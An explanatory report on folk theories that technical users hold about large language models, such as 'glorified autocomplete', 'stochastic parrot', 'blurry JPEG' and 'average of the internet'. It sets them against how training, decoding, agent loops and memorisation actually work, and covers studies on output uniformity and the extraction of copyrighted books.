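# Folk theories of language models among technical users and their effect on policy debate

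## How language models work and what a folk theory is

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates what text is likely to come next. Companies build chatbots, coding tools and search products around these models. People who use those products, write software with them or argue about them in public tend to explain a model briefly as autocomplete, the average of the internet, a database, a well-trained assistant or some sort of mind. Researchers call these explanations folk theories. They are usually partial and often wrong in places, but people still rely on them to decide what to ask a chatbot, how carefully to check its answer, or what the law should require of the company that runs it.

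The same phrase can be a folk theory in one conversation and a careful argument in another. The writer Ted Chiang's description of ChatGPT as a blurry JPEG of the web began as an analogy about compression. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026), it became a folk theory once people separated it from the point about compression and reused it as a general account of what these systems are.

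### Mental models and folk theories

"Mental model" is an older term than "folk theory" in research on how people use machines. In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman distinguished the device itself, the accurate description of it that an engineer or teacher draws up, the picture of it in a user's head (the mental model), and the researcher's reconstruction of that picture. A survey or interview produces the reconstruction, which may not match the user's mental model.

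Norman watched experienced people do arithmetic on hand-held calculators while thinking aloud. They pressed the CLEAR key repeatedly. This made sense on the basic four-function machine, where clearing every register took two presses. But people also cleared the other two types, which needed no clearing before a new problem, with remarks like "you never know". Some knew that their extra key presses did nothing, but the habit took almost no effort, worked on every calculator, and saved them from remembering how each machine behaved. Norman concluded that a mental model need not be accurate, and usually is not, so long as it gets the person to a workable result. The models Norman observed were also incomplete and unstable, and people confused features of one device with those of another.

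A common starting point for defining "folk theory" is the work of the psychologists Susan Gelman and Cristine Legare, who in 2011 wrote of "intuitive causal explanatory theories" that people build to make sense of events and act on them. In 2017 DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz, in *Algorithms ruin everything*, found that definition too narrow for their study of Twitter users. BuzzFeed News had wrongly reported in February 2016 that Twitter was about to replace its chronological timeline with one ranked by an algorithm, and the researchers gathered 102,827 tweets from the protest that followed. Most of the theories in these tweets included no mechanism and described "the algorithm" only as an outside force that would change things. The users who did explain how the ranking would work tended to make more specific complaints. DeVito and colleagues therefore widened the term to cover any informal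 theory about a technology's outcomes or consequences that guides how people react to that technology, including opinions and attitudes about those consequences.

The wider definition suits the tweets, but it also covers statements that make no claim about how anything works, such as "this will ruin Twitter." With language models, it helps to distinguish what a person believes about the mechanism, what they believe the system can do, and what they want done about it. A programmer might hold three views that don't follow from one another: that a model only predicts the next word, that it will outperform most programmers within a year, and that it should not be regulated at all.

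Researchers often use "folk theory" and "mental model" interchangeably. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027) argues that this makes it unclear what a given study is about. One workable distinction is that a folk theory is an informal, often partial explanation of how something works that guides what a person does, while a mental model is the picture a person uses to predict a system's behaviour. A mental model can then contain folk theories, along with remembered quirks and habits such as pressing a calculator's CLEAR key more often than necessary.

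### Experts have them too

"Folk" describes the kind of explanation and implies no judgement about the speaker. Lin states explicitly that the same researcher or policymaker can hold both informal and technical accounts. The usage predates language models. *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006) applies it to a belief that circulated among scientists and policymakers. They saw an impasse over genetically modified food and inferred that nanotechnology would reach the same one unless they acted differently. These insiders used their theory about the public to guide what they did next.

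Experiments suggest that formal training does not erase informal theories. Under time pressure, expert biologists fall back on the intuition that plants are not alive, and physical scientists endorse statements such as "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". *The effect of abstract versus concrete framing on judgments* reviews both findings. The parallel with language models is loose because nobody grew up with intuitions about them, but people did grow up in a world where fluent sentences came from other people.

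In this report, technical users are programmers who work with language models, people who build products on top of them, and AI researchers. These groups know different things. Someone who trains models may not know how long a particular app keeps its chat logs, and someone who builds the app may never have looked at a training run. Knowing a tool can even lead to a mistake that someone unfamiliar with it could not make. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a user who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore. That list tells the version-control program Git which files to leave out of a project's shared history, and programmers often put files with passwords on it. It does not, by itself, stop another program from opening those files, so the user may end up sending secrets to the company that runs the agent.

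Folk theories also go out of date. In *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, DeVito (2021) found that LGBTQ+ social media users had to keep re-evaluating their theories because the platforms kept changing. Chatbots change at least as fast. For example, "It knows nothing after its training date" was a fair description of many early chatbots but is a poor description of one that searches the web.

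### One question, start to finish

Suppose someone asks a current chatbot who first walked on the Moon and when people will next land there.

Most of the work that goes into the reply happened long before. In pretraining, the developer takes a very large body of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model at this stage is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, its weights. Given a sequence of tokens, it returns a probability for every token that might come next. The training program looks up the token that really did come next in the text and computes a loss:

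loss = −log p(true next token)

If "Neil" is a single token in the sentence "The first person to walk on the Moon was Neil Armstrong", and the model gives it a probability of 0.25, the loss at that point is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. A blind guess among four equally likely options would have the same loss. The program then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss across many such positions. If the probability of "Neil" rises to 0.5, the loss at that point falls to 0.69, and at a probability of 1 it is zero.

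That formula has no term for truth. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the philosopher and AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2022) compares the Moon sentence with "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to". The loss is calculated the same way for "the Shire" as for "Neil Armstrong", although the first is true only in a novel. The formula also scores only the probabilities, so it does not directly constrain how the model computes them. An argument from "it was trained to predict the next token" to a conclusion about what a model can or cannot do therefore needs a further premise about that computation.

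Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Shanahan describes one workaround, in which software adds a short hidden script before the user's question. In the script, a knowledgeable AI agent answers a couple of sample questions, so the most likely continuation is another answer in the same style.

Developers now do much more of this work in post-training. They train the model further on curated pairs of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they ask people which of several responses is better, turn those preferences into a reward signal, and adjust the weights to raise the reward. For mathematics and code, they can also reward answers that pass an automatic check. All of these methods change the weights that pretraining set, so a token's probability is no longer just an estimate of how public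 text would continue. Shanahan maintains that the basic point about likely continuations survives fine-tuning. This is true in the sense that the model still returns probabilities for the next token, but those probabilities now come from a distribution that the developer has deliberately reshaped.

The model's weights do not change when it receives the Moon question. The software around the model assembles a context, the full input that the model receives, and the user's sentence may be a small part of it. Some of the clearest public documentation covers a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, but chatbots follow a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how the agent first puts the user's request into a larger prompt and then queries the model. According to InfoQ's (2026) summary, the prompt contains general instructions, a list of the tools available, and input that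 can include files, images and details of the user's machine. OpenAI explains that the prompt for each new message also includes the earlier conversation, along with the record of previous tool calls. This resending gives a chat its continuity. It also explains why opening a fresh chat before every task resembles pressing CLEAR. Old messages would affect the answer only sometimes, but opening a fresh chat every time takes less effort than working out when they would.

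The weights probably encode Armstrong's name well, but at best they hold an old answer about the next landing. So the model may output tokens that the software recognises as a search request. The software runs the search, adds the results to the context and calls the model again, and this loop can repeat many times before the user sees a reply. Each call is still next-token prediction, but the loop as a whole looks things up and, in a coding agent, edits files and runs tests. Search can greatly improve accuracy. Lin reports that adding retrieved text to the prompt improved the accuracy of GPT-4, a 2023 model, on a factual test called FreshQA by 32.6 to 49.0 per cent over the same model without it.

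Decoding turns the model's probabilities into words. Suppose a reply so far reads "The Moon is" and the model gives "bright" a probability of 0.6, "full" 0.3 and "cold" 0.1. Greedy decoding always picks "bright". Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them. One common adjustment, temperature, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. At T = 0.5 the three probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they become roughly 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Another method, nucleus or top-p sampling, keeps the most probable tokens, in order, until their total probability reaches a threshold, and removes the rest. With a threshold of 0.8, it keeps "bright" and "full" and removes "cold". The chosen token is added to the context and the process repeats.

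Filters may check the user's message or the model's reply. They are separate from the model, though the model can also be trained to restrict the same content. In the official app for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite replies on topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Post-training has also built part of the censorship into the weights. After a reply, the provider may log the exchange, save details to a user profile for insertion into later prompts, or set the text aside to train a future model. None of this changes the weights of the model that answered.

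### Lin's four distinctions

Lin uses a working model much like this one to draw four distinctions, and diagnoses common misconceptions by identifying which of these distinctions people have failed to make.

The training objective differs from the deployed system, which is the product people use, including its instructions, tools, search, memory and filters. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, which connected a language model to US government genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Because this comparison involves several models, it isolates the effect of the tools less cleanly than the FreshQA result does. Two medical studies suggest that results also depend on how people work with the system. In a 2024 randomised trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors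 with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. In a follow-up trial, the doctor and the AI assessed each case independently before the AI wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. Doctors' accuracy reached 82 to 85 per cent, against 75 per cent with conventional resources, an improvement Lin attributes to the change in workflow.

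The distribution a model has learned differs from any single sample of its output. In the decoding example, a person could run the greedy setting a thousand times, never see "cold", and conclude that the model could not produce it. Under plain sampling, the word would appear about one time in ten. A screenshot of one bad or brilliant answer is weak evidence for the same reason. Lin advises varying the prompt and decoding settings before generalising, and reporting the settings used.

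Memory sits in three places. The weights hold a lossy compression of the training data, the context holds whatever the software has assembled for the current reply, and logs, profiles and document stores are kept outside the model. In the Moon example, Armstrong's name can come from the weights and the landing date from search results in the context, while a saved note that the user likes spaceflight would come from an outside store. The answer to "Does it remember me?" depends on which of these is meant.

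Anyone with access to the system can, in principle, check claims about those three distinctions against the engineering. Lin's remaining distinction, between competence at tasks and agency, is partly philosophical. Lin grants that models have substantial "functional understanding", roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but denies that they have human-like understanding, unified beliefs or intentions, or conscious experience. Lin's reasons are that current models lack a body, do not keep learning during use, and have no stable internal state that would support such understanding. Philosophers dispute whether understanding requires any of these. Lin's conclusion is more cautious than the working model, since Lin says the framework does not settle whether language models genuinely understand, reason or have agency.

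Shanahan instead distinguishes the bare model from the whole system built around it. Shanahan considers it a category mistake to talk of belief in the bare model, because a predictor of word sequences cannot check them against anything outside the text. For a whole system, the idea at least makes sense. Shanahan thinks a simple question-answering bot still does not qualify, but does not rule out that some system built on a language model could one day merit description in terms of beliefs and intentions. The claim that a chatbot rewrites its weights during a conversation should therefore not be classed as the same sort of misconception as the claim that it understands the question, since the first is a factual error about how current products work and the second is a position in an open argument.

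## Autocomplete and the average of the internet

People who call a chatbot "glorified autocomplete" or "the average of the internet" are usually repeating a shortened version of someone else's argument. Two of the original sources are "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," a 2021 research paper about the risks of ever larger language models, and "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web," a 2023 New Yorker essay that compares ChatGPT to lossy compression. Both are more careful than the slogans derived from them.

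### Stochastic parrots

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models were getting too big. Most of the paper concerns subjects other than the parrot metaphor, including the energy and money that training requires and the people who bear the environmental harm while getting little of the benefit. Bender and colleagues argued that text scraped from the web overrepresents younger people, rich countries and dominant points of view, and that developers should collect only as much data as they can document. They also warned about fluent text that nobody is accountable for, citing a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew.

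"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses the parrot metaphor in a passage on why machine text seems coherent. Readers automatically form a picture of who wrote a text and what that person meant, even when no person wrote it. According to the paper, the model is "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities about how they combine, "without any reference to meaning".

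This draws on an argument that the linguist Emily Bender made with Alexander Koller in 2020. They reasoned that language pairs form (sounds, letters) with meaning, but training text contains only form, so a learner that sees nothing else cannot learn meaning. In their thought experiment, a clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them, but fails when the other meets a bear and asks for help making a weapon out of sticks, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick. Bender still uses the example in the slides for a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (Bender, 2026), where she concludes that such a learner picks up only patterns in form.

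In *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview from October 2024, Bender recalled that the parrot passage had felt like "thin ice". In late 2020 people mostly used language models as parts of larger systems. A transcription program, for instance, used one to choose between possible wordings of what a speaker had said, and the meaning came from the speaker. Then companies began offering generated text as a source of information, and the phrase "stochastic parrot" became popular. The American Dialect Society made it the AI-related word of the year for 2023. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot and so was everyone else. Bender now thinks the verb "to parrot" would have been better than the noun, since actual parrots presumably have some sort of inner life.

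Many people take the phrase "stochastic parrot" to mean that a model repeats its training text word for word. Bender rejects this reading. "Stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution, so the parroting is not verbatim. Showing that a model can write a sentence nobody has written before therefore does not refute the claim.

The point about accountability holds up well, and it matters more as people rely more on generated text. The argument is weaker when it moves from "no reference to meaning" to "cannot do tasks that seem to need meaning". Bender and colleagues came close to making that inference when they wrote that language models succeed only at tasks that can be approached by manipulating form. They could cite good evidence from the time. When researchers removed accidental clues from tests of language understanding, they found that models such as Google's BERT (2018)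 had been relying on those clues. But this finding was about particular models and tests, and predictions based on the general argument have a poor record. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the 2020 paper's claim that no pure language model could complete the sentence "Three plus five equals".

### The blurry JPEG

Ted Chiang's essay begins with a photocopying error from 2013. Workers at a German construction company copied a floor plan showing three rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and the copy labelled all three as 14.13. To save space, the Xerox machine stored a single copy of any regions that looked alike, and it had treated the three labels as alike. The wrong labels were sharp, so people had less reason to suspect an error than if they had been smudged.

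Chiang (2023), in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, then imagines compressing all the text on the web to fit on a server with one per cent of the space it needs. The exact wording is lost, but the server keeps statistical regularities from which a program can restate the gist in new, grammatical sentences. On this account, a chatbot's invented facts are like the photocopier's labels, in that both are plausible filler where the original detail has been lost.

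Chiang also explained why very good compression might require something like understanding. The best way to shrink a file of a million worked sums is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator. The same reasoning lies behind the Hutter Prize, which pays people who compress a fixed piece of Wikipedia further than anyone before them. But Chiang argued that language models had not reached that point. GPT-3, the model that ChatGPT grew out of, nearly always added two-digit numbers correctly but got only ten per cent of five-digit sums right, apparently because it did not carry the 1. That was a fair reason for doubt in early 2023, but people who use the phrase now tend to repeat the conclusion without the arithmetic test that supported it.

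A week after the essay appeared, *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, objected that Chiang had picked the wrong kind of compression. A JPEG tries to recreate one particular picture. A model asked for an encyclopedia article has no need to recreate the existing one, because many other articles would do as well. The post treats the real article, x, as a random pick from the set of acceptable ones:

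|p| + log m ≈ K(x)

Here K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x exactly, |p| is the length of a program that describes the whole set, and m is the number of texts in the set. The base-2 logarithm gives the number of bits needed to identify x within the set, which would be ten bits for 1,024 acceptable articles. An ideal generator would keep p and replace those ten bits with random ones when it writes, as people add water to concentrated orange juice. According to the post, no general method can find the ideal p, so real systems will make mistakes.

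A commenter replied that Chiang's "original picture" was the knowledge in the text, not its exact wording, in which case the JPEG comparison still holds. That seems right for facts, because a date of birth has one correct value and a random replacement is an error. For a poem or an essay, the concentrate is the better comparison.

Chiang also said that the analogy would no longer apply if models began to produce text good enough to train new models on, and suspected that this would take a major breakthrough. In mathematics and programming, developers now routinely train models on model-written text. A model writes many answers, a program checks them, and the results steer further training. By Chiang's test, the analogy no longer applies in those fields, although the method relies heavily on the checks. Whether it still applies to ordinary prose is harder to judge, because no program can mark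 prose as right or wrong.

### Why next-word prediction is not a ceiling

"Autocomplete" was once a good description of language models. Bender and colleagues explain that the older n-gram models predicted each word from the words just before it, usually five or fewer. Such a program is close to a table of counts. Someone who pictures that table, and then hears that ChatGPT does the same thing with more data, will not expect much of it.

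Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, objects to that picture. R&D World quotes him explaining that a large model predicts the next word from learned features of all the words in the context, using many layers of computation, "so it's not just autocomplete". Similarly, Wright (2026) writes in *Fortune* that nobody gives a language model a dictionary, yet by the end of training it has a system for representing what words mean.

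In 2023 Hinton went further and argued that a system that predicts the next word really well has to understand the text, because "that's the only way." *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023) responds with the example of its writer, a statistics blogger, who spends much of a research meeting doing glorified autocomplete in the style of a well-trained chatbot. If people can give fluent replies this way, good prediction is not proof of deep thought. Training reinforces any computation that lowers the loss, whether it models what the text is about or relies on a shallow cue.

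Shanahan offers a more careful version of the next-token view. He grants that a great many tasks that demand intelligence in people reduce to next-token prediction, given a good enough model, and that training might produce mechanisms nobody designed. But he rejects the claim that the bare model has beliefs. In the everyday slogan, this point about belief becomes a claim about ability: the system outputs one token at a time, so it cannot plan, reason or do anything hard.

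This inference fails for a mathematical reason. The probability of any text is a product of next-token probabilities:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The equation holds for every source of text, including a mathematician typing a proof one symbol at a time, so the token-by-token format reveals almost nothing about the process behind the text. To continue "37 × 43 =" correctly, a system that has never seen the answer must somehow arrive at 1591. The real limits come from the network, which can do only so much computation per token. This is one reason models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps.

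Researchers therefore have to examine the network to find out what it computes. *Large Language Models* (van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2023) reviews early evidence that models represent the grammatical structure of a sentence and relations between word meanings, although nobody trains them to do either. Given "The capital city of the Netherlands is", a model can group "of the Netherlands" with "the capital city" and use both to arrive at "Amsterdam". The paper adds that its argument does not require the model to "really" understand anything.

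More direct evidence came in March 2025, when Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and looked for internal features, patterns of activity that go with particular concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote any of the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit", and when they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line leading up to "green". They had expected the model to choose its rhyme only on reaching the end of the line.

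Planning a rhyme several words ahead is modest, and the method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Still, their interventions changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, which is hard to reconcile with a system that takes no account of anything beyond the next token. The researchers also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. A model can therefore add correctly without carrying the 1, so the missing carry that Chiang noticed in GPT-3 is weaker evidence than it seemed.

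Reinforcement learning on checked answers also weakens the slogan, because the model is no longer learning to predict what people would write. Guo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, had a base model make many attempts at problems with checkable answers, then trained it to make the higher-scoring attempts more probable. The score depended mainly on whether the final answer was right and did not use human-written solutions. On a 2024 mathematics competition for strong school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent.

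The software around the model also matters. Lin cites PaperQA2, a 2024 system that searches for scientific papers, reads them and combines what it finds. On a test about the research literature, 85.2 per cent of the answers it gave were correct, compared with 73.8 per cent for experts with doctoral-level training, who had internet access and up to a week per set of questions.

Bender replies that competence is not understanding. The 2021 paper already asked what anyone would learn about understanding from a model that could "cheat its way through tests" by manipulating form. In the *Unsafe AI for Education* interview, Bender adds that people always experience form and meaning together, so they have trouble noticing when only form is present. The 2026 lecture gives an example of how much lies outside the words. One person wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining.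 The other says yes. The first says, "So you do think I should take my umbrella," and the other replies, "I didn't say that." Working out what a speaker has committed to takes more than knowing what the sentence means. Bender argued the case against Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI in a public debate about whether chatbots really understand, which is described in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025).

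The reply is coherent. If understanding requires a communicative intention and an awareness of the other person, a system could lack it and still write working software. But then Bender's argument gives no reason to expect the software to be bad, and people who say "just autocomplete" usually want the argument to give one. Bender also maintained in the interview that when a model's output is true or useful, "that's by chance." This stronger claim is harder to defend now. After training of the kind Guo and colleagues used, a correct answer is more probable partly because a checker rewarded correct answers. The premise that models have access only to form is also weaker than it was, since many developers now train them on images and sound as well as text.

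### The average of the internet

This slogan has no obvious single source. *Against LLM Reductionism* recounts an early example from 2019, soon after OpenAI announced GPT-2, when a machine learning researcher wrote to the blogger Scott Alexander that the model was a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher which blends up the internet". Alexander was tempted to reply that the same was true of the researcher's mother. Chiang later described the blending more specifically, as a kind of averaging. An image program fills in a missing pixel by averaging its neighbours, and Chiang suggested that ChatGPT does something similar when asked to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence.

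People now use the idea to explain everyday experience. The post *AI Made Me Basic* discusses the journalist Kashmir Hill, who followed an AI system's advice on daily decisions and ended up with a wardrobe like a J Crew catalogue. The podcaster Casey Newton told Hill that these systems steer people towards the median, which the post corrects to the mean.

Neither word describes what happens when a model writes. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.70, Sydney 0.25 and Melbourne 0.05. Three cities have no mean, and they have a median only if someone first puts them in order. They do have a mode, the most probable option, and greedy decoding picks it. With sampling, the program draws one city, and the temperature setting changes the odds:

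| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.005 |
| T = 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| T = 2 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Each output is one draw from a probability distribution. At temperature T = 1 the answer is wrong three times in ten, and at T = 2 nearly half the time, so a lower temperature is better here. Someone who wants ten different story ideas might prefer a higher one. The prompt also changes the distribution. After "Many people wrongly believe that the capital of Australia is", a competent model should put most of the probability on Sydney. Each context has its own distribution, so no single average answer underlies them all.

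The slogan is partly right. Pretraining teaches a model which continuations are common, so the model starts out favoring common phrasing. But even a perfect average of the internet would represent humanity poorly because, as Bender and colleagues argued, some groups write more of the web than others, and filtering removes more of some groups' text.

### Evidence of sameness

Comparing many outputs at once gives better support for the average theory. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked people to write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the assisted stories more creative individually, but those stories were also more alike.

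The effect persists in models newer than GPT-4. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests of the kind users make and compared answers across many models. When 25 models were each asked 50 times for a metaphor about time, most of the answers fell into two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. The models came from different companies and were sampled at a temperature of 1, so conservative decoding settings cannot be the whole explanation.

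Lin argues that bland output usually reflects product choices, such as low temperature, post-training that favours generic phrasing, and uniform instructions to the assistant. That is probably right, but a user can change only some of these. If post-training has already moved most of the probability onto rivers and weavers, drawing more samples will mostly produce more rivers and weavers. The models that companies sell can therefore produce uniform output even though next-token prediction does not mathematically require it. The defensible version of the average theory is that a model can be right about what is typical and still produce too little variety around it.

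Research on image generators, a different technology, suggests that the novelty of the output also depends heavily on how people use them. Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, studied more than 4 million artworks. After artists adopted AI, the average novelty of their work fell, but the most novel pieces by those who explored ideas successfully became more novel. Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, found a similar pattern among 31,076 creators. Each piece was less likely to be creative, but people made so many more pieces that the range of ideas still grew. In an extreme example of this approach, the film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images for an exhibition and showed about twenty.

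Some of what looks like averaging seems to result from developers' rules instead. Lin describes a 2025 study in which AI-generated pictures of the war in Ukraine left out death, injury and the suffering of children and showed too many city scenes. An average of real war photographs would include some death, injury and suffering, so rules about violent images are a more likely explanation for the omissions.

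### Mathematics as a test

Language models have helped find new mathematical results, which they should fail to do if they could only return a blend of what people had already written. Lin cites FunSearch, a system that found new mathematical constructions by pairing a language model with a program that scores its proposals. Lin also describes a 2025 study in which AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to propose and improve programs, worked on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several.

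Such systems usually include a checker, a program that tests the model's answers. If a model produces a correct argument only once in a hundred attempts, the chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent. If the checker can recognise the correct attempt, the system will nearly always deliver an answer that the model rarely produces in a single attempt. Rewarding that attempt during training makes similar ones more common.

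The Go program AlphaGo is an older example of the same logic, although it is not a language model. It improved by playing against itself, with the rules of the game determining who won. Its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol was one that a professional would almost never have played, but it was highly effective, and professionals later adopted it. Lin adds that this kind of search works best where a program can score candidates against explicit criteria, and less well where people dispute the criteria.

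No training corpus contained AlphaEvolve's improved solutions, because they were better than any previously known. Someone could still call them a remix of known techniques, but most human mathematics is a remix in that sense, so the word no longer describes a limitation. The parrot argument is harder to refute. Lean checks only form, so Bender can accept the proofs and still hold that the model has no access to meaning. That view implies that manipulating form is enough to settle a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than forty years. Models still mostly produce rivers and weavers when asked for a metaphor about time, a task that has no checker.

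## Database, memory, trained assistant and mind

"Autocomplete" and "the average of the internet" are theories about how a model puts words together. People also have theories about where the information in a reply comes from, what the system keeps from a conversation, how training shaped its manners and opinions, and whether it has a mind. Each of these theories is partly right, and many people hold several at once.

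### The database theory

The simplest version of this theory is that a chatbot finds the answer somewhere and passes it on. An interviewee in CNTI's *Chatbot Experience*, which covers users in the United States and India, described a chatbot as "just taking the information that's available on the web". Students in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI* (2024) compared ChatGPT to "an advanced Alexa" or a search engine, and one asked what made it better than Google if people had to pay for it. In interviews reported in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), some users pictured ChatGPT as a "super searcher" that runs a live keyword search of the internet, or of a database taken from it, and combines the results.

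People who work in technology think this way too. In 2025 Brachman and colleagues studied 24 employees of a large international technology company who used a chatbot to look for information. According to a summary in *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), 17 of them mentioned search when explaining how it worked, and only 9 mentioned anything like a large language model. Lin cites the study as evidence that users confuse generation with search. That is a little unfair to the participants, since they were using the chatbot to search and it did consult sources. More worryingly, many judged a response by simple features such as its length instead of the credibility of its sources, and they were very confident in responses that were wrong. Sixteen wanted to know more about the system's logic, but only 11 of those opened the details that the chatbot provided.

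Teaching people that chatbots do not search is no longer a good correction. *Generative AI Literacy* (2024), a framework of things users should know, states that a generative model is "fundamentally different from a search engine" because it produces original content and does not retrieve existing content. This was true of ChatGPT when it launched in 2022, but many products now retrieve existing pages and generate new text about them. The model can omit a qualification or the surrounding context as it writes that text. In one example from *Search Engines Post-ChatGPT* (2024), the system took information from a reliable source out of context.

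A database and a language model respond differently to a question about a person who doesn't exist. A database with no matching record returns nothing. A model without search still has a probability for every possible next token, so it may produce a plausible biography unless its training has made it likely to decline.

### Copies in the weights

A stronger version of the theory holds that the model contains its training text. For most of that text there isn't enough room. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random sequences. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so anything a model can predict about them it must have memorised. The amount levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Morris and colleagues compare this with a recent model that has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If the same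 figure holds for a model of that size, its capacity is

8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits

or about 3.6 gigabytes. That is one bit for every 520 tokens of training text.

With ordinary text it is harder to say what counts as memorised. A model that gives the right value for 2¹⁰⁰ may have stored the number or worked it out. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the model with a larger reference model that stands in for general knowledge of language, and count only the bits that the reference model cannot account for:

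memorised bits ≈ log₂ max(p_model, p_reference) − log₂ p_reference

Suppose the reference model gives a sentence a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ and the tested model gives it 2⁻¹⁰. The 30-bit difference counts as memorised. If both models give it 2⁻¹⁰, none of the sentence counts as memorised, even if the tested model can recite it perfectly. In experiments with real text, models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then memorised individual passages less and learned more general patterns.

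Even if a model stores little of each text on average, it can store a few texts almost completely. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1 per cent. To reach that threshold, a model has to give each correct token a probability of about 87 per cent, on average. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost entirely. Researchers do not fully understand why models memorise some texts this thoroughly.

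How much text a model memorises depends partly on its size. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) found an extraction rate for *The Great Gatsby* of about 1 per cent for the smallest Llama 2 model and 21 per cent for the largest, although none of them had memorised much of Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*. It also shows that a search for exact matches can miss copies. One passage had no measurable chance of coming out word for word, but an 86 per cent chance of coming out with at most five small edits. Web text can give much lower figures. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) tested models on documents from a large collection of Portuguese web pages, and over 99 per cent of the continuations matched the original for six words or fewer.

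Each side in copyright lawsuits has adopted a folk theory. Cooper and colleagues describe authors who call models giant copy machines, and companies that reply that a model contains only "statistical correlations". *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI telling the US Copyright Office in 2023 that "the models do not store copies of the information that they learn from". Measurements show that the copy-machine account is wrong about most books in most models, and that the companies' account is wrong about *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) makes a similar correction to Chiang's blurry JPEG analogy, because the compression is lossless where a model has memorised a passage exactly.

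Commercial products have extra safeguards, but these do not always work. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered long, nearly verbatim stretches of books from commercial models, although most attempts yielded 10 per cent of a book or less.

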